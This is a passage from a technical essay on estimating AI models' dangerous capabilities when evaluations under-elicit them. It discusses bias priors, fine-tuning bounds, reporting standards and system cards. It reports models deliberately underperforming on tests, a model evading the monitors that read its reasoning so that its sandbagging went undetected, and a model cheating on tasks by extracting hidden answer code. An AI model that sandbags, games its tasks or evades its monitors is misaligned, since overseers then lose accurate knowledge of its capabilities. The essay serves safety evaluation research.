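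For evaluator 4, an assessor might put the loss from the token limit at 0.1 to 0.5 logits, from missing tools at 0 to 0.4, and from the scaffold at 0.1 to 0.7. If each range covers one standard deviation either side of its centre, the total loss has a mean of 0.9 logits and a standard deviation of 0.41 if the three losses are independent, or 0.7 if they rise and fall together. Turner and colleagues also warn assessors not to base their opinion of a bias on the study's result. An assessor who sets a large shortfall because a score looks disappointing is using a belief about C, which the analyst would then count twice.

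### Whether the next model resembles the earlier ones

*Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) calls it a "strong assumption" that biases in a new meta-analysis are *exchangeable* with those already measured. Exchangeable means that, before seeing the new case, we have no reason to expect it to differ from the earlier ones in any particular direction. The bias prior for a new AI model depends on the same assumption, but we often have reason to expect a new model to differ in a particular direction.

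Newer models make better use of large token budgets. In METR's 2024 study, GPT-4's success had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. AISI later found that a limit of 2.5 million tokens shortened the best models' horizons by a factor of seven, whereas a prior based on the GPT-4 result would have put the loss near zero. Gains measured on hour-long tasks with budgets of 50 million tokens are also a poor guide to week-long work, because AISI's relationship between human time and tokens implies that such work needs billions.

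Elicitation gains measure only the distance to the best set-up of their day, so new tools and scaffolds can make earlier strong arms look weak. The type of task also matters, much as the type of outcome does in medical trials. Sterne reports that inadequate allocation concealment exaggerates benefits more when outcomes are subjective than when they are objective. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.69 for subjective outcomes and 0.91 for objective ones, where 1 would mean no exaggeration. An evaluator has similar grounds for using separate priors for tasks where a model can check its work and tasks where it cannot.

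A model may also recognise that it is being tested and underperform equally in both arms of the experiment. The measured gain is then zero however large the shortfall, for the reason given in the earlier section on exact imitation. Experiments on models that could not recognise a test, or had no reason to underperform, provide no evidence about how large this shortfall might be.

Recorded gains from better elicitation may not be representative even of past models. OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's harness because the low score puzzled its staff, and it might not have done the same for a model with an unremarkable score. METR included some groups of tasks in its 2024 study only after an agent had succeeded on at least one task in the group, which METR says may inflate the differences between agents.

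Analysts can partly test exchangeability by leaving out the newest model, predicting its gain from the others, and comparing the prediction with the result. If the newest models repeatedly gain more than predicted, the prior needs a trend or a larger variance. Sterne asks whether analysts in medicine should similarly widen the prior to allow for doubt about how relevant past evidence is to future trials. Experts can avoid the formal assumption by judging the new case directly, but their opinions presumably come from the same earlier cases.

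### Fine-tuning as grounds for an upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines when an elicitation method could support an upper bound on a model's capability rather than only a lower bound. Its main candidate is fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself, which would leave little room for deliberate underperformance. The argument is that a model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, that the training signal penalises this underperformance, and that training then removes it.

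The last step is plausible because a model that deliberately underperforms has to follow an extra line of reasoning, and dropping it is a simple change. Redwood Research compares this with training a model to stop refusing requests, which takes very few examples. The experiments with password-locked models also support this. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, but that raises the measured level and so makes an upper bound more conservative.

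Each step can fail. With few tasks, the training set may not include the ones on which the model underperforms. Suppose a developer randomly assigns five of ten tasks to training and the other five to testing. If the model underperforms on one task, that task has an even chance of being in the test set, where training cannot correct the behaviour directly. If the model underperforms on three, the chance that all three are in the test set is one in twelve. Developers sometimes deliberately make the two sets different so that training does not simply teach the tested skill, but this makes it easier for a model to behave differently on the test.

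The training signal is inadequate if people cannot recognise or demonstrate the best performance. A model that imitates human demonstrations may do worse than it would with its own strategy. Agents on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. Reinforcement learning allows a model to use its own strategies, but training never rewards the best ones if the model avoids trying them. Redwood Research suggests that people could counter this by proposing strategies and checking that the model attempts them.

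Training may also fail to remove some underperformance. Demonstrations are expensive, and training penalizes a model only slightly if it rarely holds back. A model may also be able to tell its own text from human text, in which case it could imitate demonstrations well during training and still underperform when it generates its own answers. To counter this, Redwood Research suggests mixing human and model text irregularly in the demonstrations. More speculatively, a very capable model could interfere with the training process.

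Redwood Research treats how well elicitation works as an empirical question and recommends stress-testing it on models with known hidden abilities. Success across a varied set of such models would be reasonably strong evidence that the method works regardless of how a model came to underperform. But these models were all built to underperform, a capable model might also hold back during the stress test, and researchers cannot build a test for an ability they have never observed.

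A successful stress test would support an upper limit on part of the shortfall. Suppose fine-tuning raises the model in evaluator 4's set-up from 55% to 60% on fresh tasks, and the same method left at most 0.3 logits of capability hidden in a varied set of locked models. A score of 60% is 0.41 logits, so if the new model resembles the locked ones, its capability with this scaffold and budget is at most 0.71 logits, or 67%, apart from sampling error. A better scaffold or a larger budget could still add 0.68 logits and take it to 80%, and fine-tuning within the old set-up provides no evidence against that.

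Any such bound also becomes outdated as methods improve. Redwood Research doubts that a developer's efforts could ever substitute for those of the whole research community. It proposes bounding capability only under current conditions and repeating the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods advance. This works while the developer controls the model and can respond to a higher result. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, even if a repeated evaluation gives a higher result.

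## Reporting an estimate and checking one that others report

Bounds on capability go out of date as elicitation improves, so anyone who repeats an evaluation or acts on its result needs to know what the estimate assumed. An adequate report gives, in this order, the class of elicitation methods that defines capability, the level the model showed with its sampling error, the bias prior and its source, the posterior under at least two defensible priors, the bounds, and the breakdown value for the decision at stake.

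### A one-page report for the four-evaluator example

The table below fills in these items for the running example, mostly with figures from earlier sections. The bias priors describe evaluator 4's shortfall because it is easier to judge what the best set-up missed than what an average one missed.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Elicitation class | any prompt, public scaffold or standard tool, up to 10 million tokens per task, no fine-tuning |
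| Level shown, average of four evaluators | 50% (95% interval 46% to 54%) |
| Level shown, evaluator 4 | 55% (95% interval 50% to 60%) |
| Low bias prior | exponential, mean 0.5 logits. Source: judgement |
| Middle bias prior | normal gain from stronger elicitation, mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.39, plus an exponential allowance, mean 0.3, for what the stronger set-up missed. Source: experiments on five earlier models for the gain, judgement for the allowance |
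| High bias prior | exponential, mean 1.5 logits. Source: judgement |
| Posterior, low prior | 67% at the posterior mean, 9% chance of reaching 80% |
| Posterior, middle prior | 77% at the posterior mean, 33% chance of reaching 80% |
| Posterior, high prior | 85% at the posterior mean, 45% chance of reaching 80% |
| Bounds without a cap | 55% to 100%, or 51% to 100% with sampling error |
| Bounds if evaluator 4 missed at most 1.0 logit | 55% to 77%, or 51% to just under 80% with sampling error |
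| Breakdown value for "capability is below 80%" | 1.19 logits, or 1.02 with sampling error |

All three posteriors use a flat prior on C. The low and high posteriors treat evaluator 4's level as exact, but accounting for sampling error would change their probabilities by less than one percentage point. The bounds treat evaluator 4's set-up as if the analyst had chosen it in advance.

The elicitation class comes first because every later row depends on it. The class here excludes fine-tuning, so the report doesn't cover attackers who have stolen the weights and can train the model further. An estimate for those attackers would need a new class and a larger shortfall.

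The interval from 46% to 54% is the narrowest in the table, so a hurried reader may quote it as the model's capability. Labelling that row "level shown" makes this mistake less likely. Stating the source of each prior also helps prevent misreading. Most of the middle prior's 33% comes from the judged allowance, which readers could overlook because the prior also uses experiments. A reader who trusts none of the priors can skip to the last row and ask whether evaluator 4 could have missed more than about one logit.

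### Signs of an undeclared bias prior

Published estimates often don't report the bias prior. In those cases the analyst has usually set the shared shortfall to zero, which readers can tell from the methods and the wording.

A reader checking an estimate can look at the distribution of evaluator or scaffold effects. If these effects have a mean of zero and the analyst calls the overall centre "capability", the analyst has put all the prior probability on B = 0. Hardy and colleagues also centre their effects on zero, but they extend their conclusions only to scaffolds resembling those on the leaderboard. They also compare their model estimates with results on four benchmarks they left out of the fit. This comparison can support a ranking of models but cannot reveal a shared shortfall.

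A reader can check a conclusion about "capability" by replacing the word with "score with this scaffold and token budget" and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. For example, "the model lacks the capability to exploit this flaw" becomes "the model did not exploit this flaw with this scaffold and token budget", which is no longer a reason to release the model without safeguards. Inferring the first statement from the second requires a claim about how far the score falls short of the model's capability.

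Another sign that a published interval leaves no room for under-elicitation is that its width depends only on the number of tasks. At a success rate of 50%, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about ±5 percentage points for 400 tasks and ±2.5 for 1,600. With the low bias prior from the table, the interval for capability at that success rate would run from 50% to 82% even with unlimited tasks.

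If someone claims that a model is below a threshold but gives no argument about elicitation, the reader can check the claim more exactly by working out which prior it requires. Suppose someone with only evaluator 4's result states with 95% confidence that capability is below 80%. Under a flat prior on C and an exponential prior on the bias, the mean shortfall can be at most 1.19/ln 20, or 0.40 logits. For 99% confidence, it can be at most 0.26 logits. Better elicitation raised the five earlier models' scores by an average of 0.70 logits, so whoever makes the claim should explain why this model would gain so much less.

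### What academic papers disclose

To judge a shortfall, readers need to know how the evaluators ran the model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited how often academic papers report this. They searched the OpenAlex database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, found 112,303 candidates, and kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task. The papers cover medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other fields.

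A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract. It recorded which models the researchers had tested and whether they drew conclusions about those models or about "AI" in general. It also coded eight settings: how the researchers accessed the model, sampling temperature, prompting strategy, reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffolding, and the use of several agents together. The two authors coded a sample themselves to check the model's coding. The following figures come from the 4,766 papers for which they could also obtain a machine-readable full text.

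| Information in the full text | Share of papers that disclose it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that can reason | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Tool use, for models that can use tools | 5.6% |
| Every configuration setting that applies | 1.18% (36 of 3,052) |

The share of papers that disclose every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026, and none of the 705 education papers did so. The full texts are not a random sample, since medicine makes up half of them but only 28% of the rest. When details are missing, a reader can't tell whether a low score came from a model with tools and reasoning or from one without either, and so can't choose a sensible bias prior. Missing details don't show that the elicitation was poor.

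Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI as a class. Accepting such a conclusion means generalising twice, from one set-up to the model's capability and from one model to all models. The median paper also used a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although the gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers whose evaluation dates were known rather than assumed. Under-elicitation doesn't affect these gaps if it lowers both models' scores equally, but the true gaps are wider if it lowers newer models' scores more.

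The audit illustrates how omissions could add up by applying nine downgrades, such as removing tools or turning off reasoning, which together reduce a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. This 71-point drop is not a measured elicitation shortfall, because three of the steps come from direct comparisons that also switch to an older model, the other six are interpolations, and multiplying the effects assumes they are independent.

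Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI and estimate that reporting its core items would take about 500 characters. Those items are the exact model version, the kind of capability claim, and whether reasoning was on. If evaluator 4 completed the whole checklist, readers would know the set-up but would still have to judge how much of the model's capability it missed.

### What developers promise and what they claim

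Developers have more reason than academics to discuss elicitation, because they use evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. Twelve have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment.

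One criterion is whether the company justifies its elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match what realistic attackers could do. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored 0%. Another is how the company accounts for later improvements in fine-tuning, scaffolding and other methods applied after training. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Microsoft commits in its framework to re-evaluating models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Ten companies scored 10% or less for tracking outside changes that affect risk, including the falling cost of elicitation.

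These scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues stress that practice may be better or worse. They also assess whether a commitment is present, not its quality, so even a score of 90% does not measure the shortfall. They scored Anthropic on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Developers describe a model's tests and safeguards at release in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, states that OpenAI tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Such a bound would help support OpenAI's judgment that neither model reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement. But maximum effort gives an upper bound only across effort settings, and only if performance rises with effort. In July, OpenAI had nearly tripled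 an earlier Sol version's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two harness settings. The maximum-effort result is better described as the performance shown at that effort, with a separate allowance for gains from tools and scaffolds.

A claim that a model *has* reached a threshold needs no allowance for under-elicitation, since better elicitation could only strengthen it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and under-elicitation cannot overturn that rating. The card also describes a problem for claims that a model lacks an ability. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, the monitors failed to detect deliberate underperformance in evaluations. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, so it does not show that Astra underperforms unprompted. But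 it does mean that when the monitors detect no underperformance, this is only weak evidence that there was none.

A developer can also admit that a test did not fully elicit a model's capability. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic described that model as "under-elicited" on a test of whether it could time harmful actions strategically, to a degree that undermined confidence in the result. This admission is more useful than a low score without comment, but readers would still need an estimate of the shortfall to interpret the result.

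Some cards rely on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This conclusion can hold even if Anthropic under-elicited both models, because a shortfall shared by both cancels out in the comparison. Six days after publication, Anthropic corrected one section of the card, changing "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Readers who had adjusted their estimates for performance lost at a million tokens would have had to revise them.

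Anthropic combines two arguments about Claude Opus 5 that depend on the shortfall in different ways. It judges the model's ability in AI research to be comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5, so a shortfall shared by both models again cancels out. It also says that Opus 5 is not close to substituting for the company's own researchers and engineers. The shortfall does not cancel out in a comparison with people, so readers would need a breakdown value to know how large a gap "not close" means.

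Developers sometimes apply results from one setting to another. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI generally treats safety results for that model as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with additional parallel computation. It tests the Pro version separately where it thinks the setting could affect the risks or the safeguards. Readers can disagree with this assumption because OpenAI states it and names the exceptions.

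### One set of runs and three time horizons

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how to report a result that depends on an assumption. The model often cheated on METR's software tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore published the model's time horizon at 50% success under three ways of treating the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
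|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

All three figures come from the same runs, so the dispute is about which results should count as successes, not about elicitation. The choice changes the estimate more than twentyfold, far more than sampling error does under the standard method. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so it isn't a neutral choice, and it is why that interval is so wide.

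METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It says it based its judgement that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. Both are outside information about C.

An evaluator could use the same layout for elicitation, with one line for each assumption about the shortfall. For Sol, this would add uncertainty to every line of the table, because a better scaffold might lengthen the horizon under any scoring rule. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so a different set-up might change both how many tasks the model solves without cheating and how much the scoring rule affects the result.

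### When the choice of prior changes the decision

The three bias priors in the report give the model a 9%, 33% or 45% chance of reaching 80%. Whether this disagreement matters depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a false alarm, meaning safeguards on a model that did not need them, costs 1 unit. A missed danger, meaning release without safeguards of a model that can reach 80%, costs M units. If p is the chance that the model can reach 80%, then

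expected cost with safeguards = 1 − p

expected cost without safeguards = p × M

Safeguards are the cheaper choice when p is greater than 1/(1 + M).

| Cost of a missed danger (M) | Add safeguards if p exceeds | Low prior (9%) | Middle prior (33%) | High prior (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | no | no | no |
| 1.5 | 40% | no | no | yes |
| 9 | 10% | no | yes | yes |
| 19 | 5% | yes | yes | yes |

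In the top and bottom rows, the choice of prior doesn't change the action, so the developer can stop arguing about it. The priors lead to different actions only when a missed danger is between about 1.2 and 9.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who believes it would be a hundred times as bad can add safeguards without a better estimate of the shortfall.

Where the priors lead to different decisions, one mistake may be much worse than the other. With M = 9, which matches the costs in the earlier example, a developer who holds the low prior expects to save only 0.07 units by leaving the safeguards out. If the high prior is right, leaving them out is worse than adding them by 3.5 units on average. A developer who cannot choose between these priors and has no time for another experiment should therefore add the safeguards.

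With M still at 9, the low and high priors lead to different actions only if the best set-up solves between 11% and 56% of the tasks. Below 11%, neither prior makes a success rate of 80% likely enough to justify safeguards, and above 56%, both do. Evaluator 4's score of 55% is barely inside this range. If a slightly better scaffold raised it by two points, both priors would justify safeguards.

Higher thresholds make agreement harder to reach. If the danger begins at a success rate of 95%, the low prior puts the chance of danger at 0.4% and the high prior puts it at 16%. The two then disagree whenever a missed danger is between about 5 and 240 times as bad as a false alarm. This range covers many realistic cases, and more scores from similar set-ups would hardly narrow it.

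Developers can also build caution into the safeguards instead of the estimate. Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. Such a margin protects only the decision it was made for. Anyone who later uses the same capability estimate to decide how securely to store the model's weights has to make their own allowance for under-elicitation.
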